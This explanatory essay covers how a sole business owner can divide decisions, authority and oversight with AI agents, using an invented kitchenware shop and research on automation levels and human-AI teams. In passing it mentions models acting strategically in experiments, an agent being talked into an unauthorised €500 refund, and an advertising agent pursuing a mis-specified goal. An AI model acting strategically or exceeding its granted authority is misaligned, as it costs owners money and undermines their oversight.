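# How people and AI agents divide decisions and responsibility in small organisations

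## What does it mean to run an organisation with AI agents?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model and tools to pursue a goal someone gave it, for example by sending messages or placing orders. A business can hand agents work that employees or contractors used to do, from answering customers to keeping the books. This raises old management questions about who may decide what, who checks whom, and who answers for mistakes, but now software does most of the work and few people are around to watch it. The extreme case is the one-person company, which has one owner and no employees. Ma reports in *How agentic AI could reshape what it means to be a founder* that Chinese local governments are trying to attract such companies with free offices and computing vouchers.

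### Agents, chatbots and older business software

People who build agents have not agreed on a definition. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) recorded a short one, "models using tools in a loop", from a workshop at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. A developer gives a language model a written goal and a list of tools, with a description of each. The model writes a request to use one of the tools, an ordinary program carries out the request and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. The loop runs until it reaches a limit, the model produces a final answer or a person stops it.

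Definitions of an AI agent differ over how much independence it must have. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) requires only that an AI system has tools that let it act. *ASTELD* (2026), a proposed scheme for classifying agents, also requires memory that lasts between sessions, multi-step planning, and freedom to act without a person's approval at each step. Staufer, Feng and colleagues, who compiled the 2025 AI Agent Index of 30 agent products, look for a combination of autonomy, complex goals, direct action on the outside world and an ability to cope with vague instructions. Under *ASTELD*, a system that needs its owner's approval before every action is not an agent. Anthropic's looser definition suits a business better, since an owner can change how much approval is required without changing the software.

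Unlike older tools, an AI agent can work out what a request requires and then do it. Suppose a customer emails a shop to say that a mug bought as a present arrived cracked, and asks the shop to sort it out before Saturday. A conventional returns system can't act on the email. The customer has to find the form and tick "damaged", and the system then applies a rule that a programmer wrote. A chatbot can write an apology and explain the returns policy, but it doesn't arrange a replacement. An agent can look up the order, find that a replacement sent by ordinary post would arrive on Monday, send one by courier instead, write to the customer and record the cost. *The Integrator Advantage* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026), a position paper on small and medium-sized companies, argues that the main use for agents is this work of connecting systems, which varies too much for fixed scripts and requires more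 than conversation.

This flexibility makes instructions less clear. A click on a refund button is unambiguous, but a free-form message needs interpreting. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) points out that an agent therefore has to work out both what a request means and how much authority it has to meet it. "Sort this out" might cover a refund, a courier at three times the price of the mug, or both.

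### One owner, four agents

Take an online shop that sells kitchenware and has one owner and no employees. The shop is an invention, and so are all its figures. Four agents do most of its daily work:

| Agent | What it does | Actions a day |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Answers messages, issues refunds | 70 |
| Purchasing | Reorders stock, writes to suppliers | 10 |
| Advertising | Places and pauses adverts, changes bids | 15 |
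| Bookkeeping | Records sales and bills, matches them to the bank statement | 25 |

That makes 120 actions a day that the agents could ask the owner to approve. The count leaves out lookups and drafts, which change nothing outside the agent's own workspace. Alibaba already sells solo shopkeepers a set of agents that handles supplier matching, negotiation, payments and store management, according to Ma. Ma's account is enthusiastic but gives no error rates.

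In an organisation run with AI agents, the owner is the principal, meaning the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. Delegation means giving someone or something a task and the authority to carry it out. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, distinguishes delegation from merely dividing up work, because delegation also assigns responsibility and so raises the question of who is accountable for the outcome.

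In practice the owner has to write a brief. For the purchasing agent it might run as follows.

- **Goal:** keep the forty best-selling lines in stock.
- **Tools:** the stock database, an email account and the ordering account.
- **Permissions:** order from six approved suppliers, but never add a supplier or change payment details.
- **Budget:** €400 an order and €2,000 a week, with a separate cap on the cost of running the model.
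- **Reporting:** a list of orders every evening, and an immediate message if a supplier raises a price by more than a tenth.

Tomašev and colleagues would add proof that the agent can do the task. Koch and Wellbrock put much the same content on a one-page "agent charter", which also names a human owner, the measures of success and a procedure for shutting the agent down. An owner in a hurry will probably skip the shutdown procedure, but it matters more in a one-person company than in a staffed office, because an agent with access to the ordering account can keep ordering while the owner is asleep.

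A careful brief can still go wrong. Economists have long studied the principal-agent problem, in which the person who does the work has aims of their own and may withhold information or put those aims first. Tomašev and colleagues think that most present AI agents arguably have no such hidden agenda, though they cite laboratory experiments in which models behaved strategically. They worry about a more everyday problem, a goal that fails to capture what the principal wanted. If the owner tells the advertising agent to maximise visits, it can follow that instruction and still spend the money on attracting visitors who never buy anything.

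The brief also assigns decision rights. A decision right is the recognised power to settle a question for the organisation, such as whether to refund a customer or which supplier to use. An agent can have a task without the right to make the related decision, as when the purchasing agent prepares every order but only the owner may place them. Technical permission is also distinct from a decision right. Suppose the owner's instructions allow the customer agent to refund up to €50, but the payment account accepts refunds of any size. The agent can then make refunds it has no right to make, and the owner may not notice until a persistent customer talks it into refunding €500. Employees mostly stay within their rights out of habit and because they could lose their jobs, but with software the owner needs to set the limit in the payment account itself.

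### Responsibility, accountability and liability

Responsibility is having a task to do, accountability is having to explain and answer for the result, and liability is having to pay or be punished under the law. In everyday speech, people use the three words almost interchangeably.

Suppose a cooking school asks the shop whether a certain pan works on induction hobs. The customer agent says it does, the school buys twelve, and none of them heats up. The agent was responsible, since answering the question was its task. The owner is accountable, since the school will want a person to explain how the shop got it wrong and what will happen now. The shop could be liable, or the manufacturer could share liability if its data sheet was wrong, depending on contracts and consumer law.

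If an employee had written the reply, the employee would answer to the owner and the owner to the school. An agent can produce a log or an explanation of its reply, but it has no wages, job or reputation at stake when it does so. The owner therefore answers directly to the customer, but may never have seen the question.

Researchers disagree about how much responsibility and accountability an organisation can pass on. Tomašev and colleagues define intelligent delegation as including the transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability, and they allow the recipient to be an AI. They also warn that without a workable scheme for this transfer, responsibility becomes so diffuse that nobody can tell who is to blame. Koch and Wellbrock want people to retain both responsibility and accountability. Their position fits the shop better on accountability, but not on responsibility in the narrow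 sense of having the task, because the owner had deliberately handed the job of answering customers to the agent.

Suppliers also make responsibility harder to assign. Most products in the AI Agent Index run on a model from one of a few large developers, with one or more layers of other software on top, and Staufer and colleagues conclude that no single party in the chain bears clear responsibility. The reply about the pan involved the company that trained the model, perhaps another that sells the customer agent, and the owner who wrote the agent's instructions, but the cooking school has dealt only with the shop.

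### What a small organisation lacks

In a company with several hundred staff, one clerk orders goods, another confirms that they arrived, and a third checks the invoice against both records before anyone pays. Accountants call this segregation of duties: no one person may start, approve, carry out and record the same transaction. The rule makes fraud harder and also catches honest mistakes. A shop owner who works alone has no other people to share these duties with. Before agents, the owner did both the buying and the bookkeeping, but had at least seen each order. With four agents, an order, its delivery and its entry in the accounts can all go through without a person looking at any of them.

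Small organisations also lack specialist departments. Koch and Wellbrock propose a "minimal" set of fourteen controls for smaller companies that use agents, including a register of agents, a classification of risks, an audit trail, a process for incidents, a business owner and a technical owner. They write for firms with employees to train and roles to fill. In the kitchenware shop, one person is both the business owner and the technical owner, and also handles legal matters and packs the parcels. Some of the fourteen controls can be reduced to a line in a notebook. An incident process is harder to reduce, because somebody has to understand what the agent did before they can put it right.

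The third shortage is spare attention. A larger firm can assign someone to supervise the agents and find cover for holidays. The shop's owner has nobody to share the approvals with and has to fit supervision around all the work the agents don't do. Approving each step also becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Anthropic found some evidence of this among the businesses and developers that build on its models. People were involved in some way in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Those figures cover customers of every size, and Anthropic used its own model to classify the actions, so they are weak evidence about sole owners.

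Small size also has advantages. The owner knows the suppliers, the regular customers and the bank balance, and can change an agent's limits without going through a committee. Koch and Wellbrock argue that a firm can buy a model but not the working knowledge of its own invoices and exceptions, and a sole owner usually has that knowledge already. However, the owner has little time to apply it and no colleague who might notice when it is wrong.

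### What agents can do in late 2026

How much all this matters depends on how often agents get things wrong, which varies a great deal with the work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates how long a human expert needs for each task and then works out how an agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). On METR's original chart, the length of task that the best models could complete doubled about every four months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks in an update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker where the work calls for judgement,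 and they fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Figures from inside OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, are more modest than the chart might suggest. The company tracks how often agents complete its researchers' tasks with no human intervention. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours, as reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. The rate was 79% for monitoring the training of a model and 25% for writing the software that serves models to users. Some work that looked finished contained mistakes that took substantial correction. OpenAI was also assessing its own product, and the users were unusually expert. The commentator Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*,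 takes such data as evidence that benchmarks overstate the models' abilities, because benchmark designers favour tasks that a program can mark.

The success rate is lower still on paid freelance projects, such as architecture and game development. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on these projects and has human judges assess the work. When it began, the best agent produced work of professional quality on 2.5% of the projects. Eight months later, in mid-2026, the best agent did so on 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*. Developers have released stronger models since.

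None of these tests closely resembles running a kitchenware shop. Nearly half of the agent actions that Anthropic sampled in late 2025 and early 2026 were in software engineering, while customer service, finance and e-commerce each made up a few per cent at most, so there is less evidence about the shop's kind of work. Most of the shop's 120 daily actions are also short, so how long a task an agent can sustain matters less than whether anyone can check the result. Matching a bill to the bank statement and choosing between a refund and a phone call for an angry regular each take a minute, but the bank statement can only show whether the match was right.

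## Which tasks should people keep?

Engineers call dividing work between people and machines "function allocation". Much of the research on it comes from cockpits, control rooms and industrial plants, where trained operators supervised the machines. The owner of the kitchenware shop has no such staff, can keep only a few tasks, and so has to choose them well.

### Lists of strengths and weaknesses

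In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control that included eleven statements about what people and machines each do better. The list, which de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reprint in full, runs like this when slightly shortened:

| People did better | Machines did better |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint sights and sounds | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly |
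| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Reasoning deductively, including calculation |
| Reasoning inductively | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Taken literally, the list means automating whatever machines do better and leaving the rest to people. Engineers later nicknamed this approach MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". Fitts and his nine co-authors were more cautious than many of their readers. They warned that nobody could foresee what machines might do in future, and they mentioned cost, training and the upkeep of human skills as other considerations.

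Much of the left-hand column is now out of date. A language model can recognise patterns, recall facts from an enormous store of text and improvise, for example by sending a replacement mug by courier. The right-hand column has also become less dependable. Fitts's machines were good at routine work because they did the same thing every time, whereas a language model can give two different answers to the same question. Judgement has lasted best, and METR's 2026 tests still found models weaker at work that requires it. But an owner who uses such a list to divide the shop's work may have to divide it again whenever a developer releases a new model.

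In 1963 Nehemiah Jordan objected to lists comparing what people and machines do well. He accepted that the statements in them were true but rejected the comparison. He argued that once an engineer describes a person's work in the terms used for machines, somebody can eventually build a machine that does it better, so every comparison ends with the person's removal. Jordan thought people and machines were complementary, and that designers should ask how each could support the other. Fitts had seen the same difficulty in 1962, when he wrote that if we understood how a person performs a function, we could in principle build a device to do it, and that our failure to build one only shows our ignorance of psychology.

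De Winter and Dodou reply that the 1951 list had already credited people with abilities that nobody could describe mechanically, such as inductive reasoning. That defence has weakened since they wrote, because developers train language models on examples, and a model can learn to answer an angry customer without anyone first setting out the steps.

They have a stronger case when they complain that a designer can't use complementarity to decide whether to automate a given task. The list does give a testable answer. The shop's owner needs both ideas. A trial can show whether the owner or the agent matches bills to the bank statement more accurately, but it won't show that the agent would do better still if the owner told it which supplier always invoices late.

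### Ten levels and four stages

Fitts's list allows only two outcomes for each task. Sheridan and Verplank, who studied remotely controlled undersea equipment, offered ten in 1978. Their scale describes the level of automation, meaning how much of a task the machine does. Applied to a refund, it looks like this:

| Level | What the computer does | A refund in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The owner reads the complaint and decides |
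| 2 | Offers a full set of options | The agent lists every possible remedy |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | It offers a refund or a replacement |
| 4 | Suggests one | It recommends a refund of €18 |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | It pays once the owner agrees |
| 6 | Allows limited time for a veto, then acts | It pays at six o'clock unless the owner objects |
| 7 | Acts, then always tells the person | It pays and sends the owner a note |
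| 8 | Acts, and tells the person only if asked | It pays, and the owner can look it up |
| 9 | Acts, and tells the person only if it decides to | It reports only refunds it classes as unusual |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | It pays, and the owner has no say |

The biggest practical change comes between levels 5 and 6, when the agent stops needing the owner's approval and acts unless the owner objects. An agent at level 6 can therefore make a payment while the owner is asleep, whereas one at level 5 would wait for approval.

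*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each stage has its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. A single level of automation for the whole task would poorly describe an agent that reads every complaint by itself but leaves every decision to the owner.

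The model also includes a procedure for choosing the levels. A designer proposes a level for each stage and first considers how it would affect the person's mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency (a tendency to stop checking) and skills. The designer then considers how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision or action would be, and adjusts the level if necessary. Starting with the effects on the person makes sense for a business that still depends on one person, because even a reliable agent can leave the owner unable to cope when it fails. A shopkeeper comparing products would probably start with reliability instead, since that is what suppliers advertise.

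For refunds, the agent can gather all the information, including the customer's message, the order, the delivery record and any photograph. This saves the owner dozens of searches with little loss of awareness, as long as the agent shows what it found. The agent can also do most of the analysis, but less reliably in some cases. It can easily check whether a return falls within thirty days, but a photograph may not show whether the courier or the customer cracked a mug.

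The level for the decision depends largely on how much harm errors do. Say the agent makes ten refunds a day averaging €20, and one in twenty is a mistake. The shop then loses about €10 a day. If the owner needs three minutes to check each refund, checking all ten takes half an hour and saves at most €10, so the agent may as well decide and report afterwards, at level 7. The owner has more reason to see refusals before they go out, because a customer whom the agent wrongly turns away may never come back, and the refusal may break consumer law. The final stage, making the payment, can be automatic as long as the payment account enforces the limit.

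In purchasing, the agent can again gather the information, such as stock counts, past sales and suppliers' prices. It should do less of the analysis alone. It can forecast next month's sales from last year's, but the owner may know that a café that bought forty mugs last March has closed. If the agent lists its assumptions beside the forecast, the owner can correct them.

Suppose the agent places five €400 orders a week, and one in twenty is for stock the shop can never sell. The expected loss is €100 a week, and checking all five orders takes a quarter of an hour. A minute spent checking orders can therefore save up to twenty times as much as a minute spent on refunds, and checking also keeps the owner familiar with prices. This suggests level 5 for orders, with the owner approving each one before the agent places it, since the owner would gain nothing by typing in approved orders by hand.

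The four stages fit language-model agents less neatly than they fit older control systems. An agent chooses which records to look up, and often looks up more after it has begun to act, so the stages overlap. The owner can still separate them, but only through permissions. For instance, a purchasing agent with read-only access to the ordering account can gather and analyse information but can't buy anything.

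### What happens to the person's skills

A division of work that suits an owner in the first month may not suit them two years later, because people lose abilities they don't use. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, made this argument about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate everything they can and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of remaining tasks, with little support for any of them. The irony in her title is that the operator's contribution may become more crucial as the control system becomes more advanced.

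People's contribution includes taking over when something goes wrong. Bainbridge describes how an experienced operator changes a plant's output with a few small adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct repeatedly. An experienced operator who has only monitored the plant for a long time may have become a novice again. The operator also has to take over when the plant is behaving strangely and the job demands more skill than usual.

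Knowledge fades in a similar way, since people most easily remember what they use often. They learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. They also need to know its current state. Operators who ran plants by hand would come into the control room up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what was happening. Someone who takes over suddenly can't prepare this way. Bainbridge feared that the automated plants of her day relied on skills their operators had learned under manual control, which the next generation would never learn.

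The operator's other task, watching for faults, is hardly easier. Bainbridge cites studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when little was happening. Making operators keep a log may not keep them alert, because they can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it, makes faults even harder to catch. Bainbridge calls monitoring an "impossible task" when a company has installed the computer because it decides better than the operator, since the operator then has no good basis for overruling it.

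She suggested that operators could control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Alarms could take over the routine watching, machine failures should be obvious, and a process that is cheap and simple to stop should stop automatically. She concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person, may need the most spending on training. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained.

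Much of this applies to the shop. The customer agent answers the easy questions, so the owner gets the angry and ambiguous ones without the ordinary messages that used to show what customers wanted. An owner who hasn't negotiated with a supplier for two years will be slow to spot a bad price. Someone who sold kitchenware without agents for ten years can draw on that experience for a while, but someone who started with agents never had it. The owner also still answers to customers for whatever happens. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) warns against turning active controllers into passive monitors when society holds them responsible for the outcome.

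Other parts of Bainbridge's argument apply less well to a shop. Few emergencies there unfold in seconds, so the owner can usually pause the agents and spend an evening working out what happened. But pausing them doesn't recover money they have already paid out. An agent can also summarise recent events in plain English, which no control system could do in 1983, but the summary comes from the software whose work the owner has begun to doubt.

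Bainbridge described checking a computer's decisions as an impossible task for a person. She had in mind decisions that a programmer could fully specify, which a computer makes faster and more accurately than anyone could check them. With agents, the task is only sometimes impossible. Many of an agent's decisions can't be fully specified, and the owner may be an excellent judge of them, such as whether a reply will soothe a particular regular customer. Checking is still impossible where the agent is better than the owner. For example, an owner who can't forecast demand can't tell a good forecast from a plausible bad one.

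A plant might behave in much the same way for years, so its operators could learn how it behaved. A language model can change with each update. The shop's owner may learn that the bookkeeping agent misreads Italian invoices, only for the next model to fix that and start confusing credit notes with bills. Bainbridge's hands-on sessions, such as recording one morning's bills by hand each week, would help the owner stay in practice at bookkeeping, but the owner's knowledge of the agent could still go out of date. To find out what has changed, the owner could rerun a few dozen old cases with known answers after every update.

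### Automation changes the work

Bainbridge already thought that assigning each task to whoever does it best was no longer enough. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, went further and rejected the whole method. Dividing work by lists of strengths assumes that a machine can take over one piece of work and leave the rest as it was. Dekker and Woods argue that automation changes what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. Instead of asking who does what, they would ask of people and machines, "How do we make them get along together?"

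Handing a task to an agent can create new tasks for people, as the shop's refunds show. Before the shop used an agent, the owner answered complaints in the evening and customers waited. The agent answers in seconds at any hour, so customers may write more often, and some will discover that a second, angrier message gets a better offer. The owner now writes refund rules, reads samples of conversations and looks for people who exploit the agent. These tasks didn't exist before, so comparing the owner's replies with the agent's would not have predicted them.

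Dekker and Woods also denied that people and computers have fixed strengths and weaknesses. Frequent model releases have strengthened that point, at least for computers. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that procedures and automation would seldom work without human variability, which designers tend to regard as a fault to control. A shop owner, for example, is probably right to break the returns policy for a customer of fifteen years, even though doing so is inconsistent.

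Owners still have to make immediate decisions, such as whether an agent may place orders. De Winter and Dodou report several complaints that work on human-machine cooperation offers too little practical guidance, including Sheridan's remark in 2004 that nobody had yet worked out what such cooperation means in useful terms. They add that theories of teamwork are hard to prove wrong. *Incorporating a ‘ladder of trust’ into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024) takes a milder position, describing allocation as a search through alternative arrangements and their trade-offs, including effects on trust and on the design of people's jobs. An owner can follow that advice by treating any division of work as a trial and reviewing after a month what new work it has created.

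### What the experiments found

In 2014 Linda Onnasch and three colleagues published a meta-analysis that pooled 18 experiments to test whether more automation leaves people less prepared for failure. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. A degree counted as higher if the machine did more within a stage or took on a later stage. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the team ranked the conditions in each experiment and calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how closely two rankings agree on a scale from −1 to +1.

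When the automation worked, more automation was associated with better performance (tau = +0.51). When it failed and people had to take over, more automation was associated with worse performance (−0.34, from nine studies). The team calls this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall farther. People with more automation also tended to be less aware of the system's state (−0.29). They reported a lower workload (−0.24), but the results varied widely between studies and the overall effect was of borderline statistical significance.

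The trade-off was sharper in six experiments where automation moved from analysing information to selecting an action, with tau at +0.68 when the automation worked and −0.90 after it broke down. The second figure comes from fewer than six experiments because some did not test a breakdown, and the team looked for this boundary only after seeing the main results. Most participants across the 18 experiments were students, and the analysis ranked the conditions without measuring how large the differences between them were. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with Kaber that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex real systems, and that research should move out of artificial settings.

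Even so, the finding suggests a problem with the purchasing arrangement above, because an agent that proposes an order has already selected the action. The owner may catch a bad order when approving it, but approving orders gives less practice than deciding what to buy. The owner could get some of that practice with little extra work by choosing a few orders from scratch each month before looking at the agent's proposals.

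Another group of experiments tests whether a person and an AI system together do better than either alone while the system is working. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It uses Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the usual spread in results. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

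The averages combine very different results. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One of the included studies used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI when they shouldn't.

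The type of task mattered too. Combining people with AI lowered performance on decisions between fixed options (g = −0.27) and seemed to raise it on creative work such as writing (g = 0.19), though the gain could have been chance. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance, and their combined result was positive but far too uncertain to rely on.

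Those experiments mostly used systems that predate today's language models. The same team has since built *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a meta-analysis of generative AI that updates itself. Its October 2026 run covered 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier study. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 54 experiments, with 171 effect sizes, also measured the AI alone, and in those the combination again did worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18). Leaving out eight outlying experiments reduced the loss to −0.20. The intervals for the 2024 and 2026 results overlap, so there is no good evidence that combinations have become either worse or better.

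Newer experiments provide more support for dividing up the work. Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, whether compared with people alone or with whichever of the two did better alone. Gains over people alone were also larger when the AI gave explanations, whereas the 2024 analysis had found no significant effect of explanations. Vaccaro and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory. They made many comparisons without correcting for how many they made, and experiments that divide up the work may differ in other ways from those that don't.

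AI agents did the searching, reading and extraction for the 2026 analysis, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each step, so they may have missed some errors. Because the analysis included only peer-reviewed studies, many of the experiments probably used models older than those on sale in late 2026. The results don't show how working with AI affects skill over time, so they can't confirm or rule out Bainbridge's worry.

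To apply the headline result, a small business needs to know whether the person or the agent does the task better alone. Experimenters find that out afterwards, from tests with known answers. The shop's owner can run a similar test for bookkeeping by recording fifty old bills without help and comparing the errors with the agent's. If the agent makes clearly fewer errors, checking its every entry is likely to waste time and may introduce mistakes. Checking an occasional sample would still show whether the agent has got worse. The choice of next spring's range is harder to test, because the results may take months to arrive and won't show how the rejected products would have sold.

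The experiments also mainly measure speed, accuracy and quality, but an owner may have other reasons to keep a task. Some customers want a person to answer a complaint, and some owners went into business because they enjoy choosing stock. Where the owner stays involved, the evidence gives some support for dividing the job into parts. In purchasing, the owner could predict which café and restaurant customers will reorder while the agent works out quantities and delivery dates, so neither has to recheck the whole order.

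### Levels of autonomy for AI agents

Researchers have recently written new scales for AI agents. Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels and name each after the part the user plays:

| Level | Who does what | Possible use in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user directs every action | The owner tells the agent to pause one advert |
| 2. Collaborator | Both plan and carry out the work, and the user can edit it or take over at any point | Owner and agent write a difficult letter to a supplier |
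| 3. Consultant | The agent leads and asks the user for expertise and preferences | The agent plans the spring range and asks which colours regular customers like |
| 4. Approver | The agent asks only if it fails, meets a high risk or reaches a point that needs approval | The agent pays ordinary refunds and asks before refusing one |
| 5. Observer | The agent does everything, while the user can read its logs and switch it off | The agent matches bills to the bank statement |

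Feng and colleagues' level names are easy to confuse with those of an older scale by Morris and colleagues (2023), which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces. Morris and colleagues named their levels after the AI's role, so their "AI as a consultant" contributes only when a person calls on it. In Feng and colleagues' third level, the user is the consultant and the agent is in charge. An owner buying a "consultant" agent should ask the seller which scale the term comes from.

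The scales also differ over what determines autonomy. Morris and colleagues expect higher levels to become available as models grow more capable. Feng and colleagues treat the level as a design choice, separate from capability, so an owner can keep a very capable agent at level 2. This second view is more useful for a shop, because a better model doesn't make a mistaken €400 order cheaper to fix. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading the risks of agents that companies build for their own use, adopts the five levels and calls for stricter controls at each higher one.

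A five-level scale gives one number to a job with several parts, a weakness that Parasuraman and colleagues also found in a ten-level scale. The purchasing agent might gather prices at level 5, forecast demand at level 3 and place orders at level 4. Labelling the whole agent "level 4" would hide the level 3 forecasting, where the owner's knowledge is most useful. The scale is more useful to owners if they grade each part of a job separately.

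Feng and colleagues also list unsolved design problems. At level 4, they ask how to stop users from losing interest and giving meaningless approvals. At level 5, where the user can intervene only with an emergency off switch, they ask what should happen after someone presses it. For example, a supplier may already be packing the order when the shop's owner switches off the purchasing agent.

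## Who should decide what?

The scales of autonomy describe how much an agent does before it asks a person. An owner also has to settle who may propose a decision, who may approve it and who reviews the result. Economists have studied these questions in ordinary companies for decades, and two of their ideas apply well to a shop run with agents.

### The four steps of a decision

In *Separation of Ownership and Control*, Fama and Jensen (1983) divide a decision into four steps. Initiation is proposing how to use the organisation's resources. Ratification is choosing which proposals go ahead. Implementation is carrying them out, and monitoring is measuring how well the people involved performed and rewarding them accordingly. When the kitchenware shop buys forty saucepans, the purchasing agent drafts the order (initiation), the owner approves it (ratification), the agent places it (implementation),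 and three months later the owner checks how many have sold (monitoring).

Fama and Jensen call proposing and carrying out a decision "decision management", and ratifying and monitoring it "decision control". The management steps belong together because the person who knows enough to propose something usually knows enough to do it. Control belongs with somebody else if the person managing the decision doesn't bear its financial consequences. Those consequences fall on the residual claimants, who keep whatever remains after the business has paid everyone it promised to pay. In a large company these are the shareholders. Managers are spending the shareholders' money, so a board of directors ratifies and monitors the managers' main decisions.

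In a small firm where one person owns the business and has most of the relevant knowledge, Fama and Jensen saw little need for different people to propose and approve decisions, because the owner bears the losses from bad ones. A shopkeeper without agents can therefore propose, approve, carry out and check an order alone.

AI agents bring the problem back because they manage decisions without bearing the losses. If a purchasing agent buys saucepans that never sell, the owner loses the money. By Fama and Jensen's reasoning, the owner should keep the power to ratify and monitor the agent's decisions, even in a business that was previously too small to separate these roles from managing decisions.

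Fama and Jensen's theory needs two adjustments for software agents. They worried mainly about self-serving managers, and monitoring worked on those managers through pay, promotion and the threat of dismissal. None of these affects an agent, so the owner has to act on what monitoring reveals by changing the agent's instructions, limits or model. Ratification also has to be quicker than in a boardroom, because the agents take 120 actions a day. The owner can ratify a whole class of decisions in advance, much as a board approves a budget and lets managers spend it. For example, the owner can approve all refunds of up to €50 for goods that arrive broken, and never see most of them.

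### Formal and real authority

Approving a proposal is only a check if the approver knows something about it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Its model shows how someone can keep formal authority but lose real authority.

A principal and a subordinate choose among several projects. At least one would be a disaster, so anyone who can't tell the projects apart prefers doing nothing to picking at random. The principal's favourite project is worth *B* to the principal. The subordinate's favourite is worth only *αB* to the principal, where *α* lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far their interests agree. Both study the projects, and the probability of learning what they are worth is *E* for the principal and *e* for the subordinate. More study raises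 these probabilities but takes effort.

Suppose the principal has formal authority. A principal who is informed picks their own favourite. A principal who is uninformed accepts whatever an informed subordinate recommends, because *αB* is better than nothing. If neither is informed, nothing happens. The principal's expected gain is therefore

*E·B* + (1 − *E*)·*e·αB* − the cost of studying.

The subordinate's recommendation settles the matter with probability (1 − *E*)·*e*, and this is the subordinate's real authority.

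Suppose the best possible spring order would earn the shop €1,000, and the purchasing agent's choice is worth 80% of that to the owner (*α* = 0.8). The agent works out what to buy 90% of the time (*e* = 0.9). If the owner never studies the orders, the expected gain is €720 and the agent decides 90% of the time. If the owner studies enough to be informed half the time, the expected gain rises to €860 and the agent's real authority halves to 45%. The studying is worthwhile only if the owner values the evenings it takes at less than the extra €140.

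If a better model raises both of the agent's figures to 0.95, the owner can expect about €903 without studying, and studying half the time adds only €49. The owner may sensibly stop reading the orders. Real authority moves to the agent as it improves, even though the rule that the owner must approve hasn't changed.

An owner who approves everything unread has set *E* to zero. The formal authority is still worth something, since the owner can start reading tomorrow or refuse an order that looks odd at a glance. But the agent is choosing the stock, and an accountant or a court looking at a log full of the owner's approvals would wrongly think the owner was. Reading the agent's summary may not help much, because the principal in the model learns about the projects independently, whereas the agent has chosen what goes into its summary.

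Aghion and Tirole also argued that handing over formal authority encourages subordinates to put more effort into finding good projects, because the boss can't overrule them. A human buyer whose suggestions the owner keeps rejecting will eventually stop looking for new suppliers. An agent will generally search as thoroughly as its instructions and budget allow, however often the owner says no. The main reason to let an agent decide alone is therefore to save the owner's time, and the owner can overrule it without worrying that it will search less.

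### Andon Market, a shop with an AI manager

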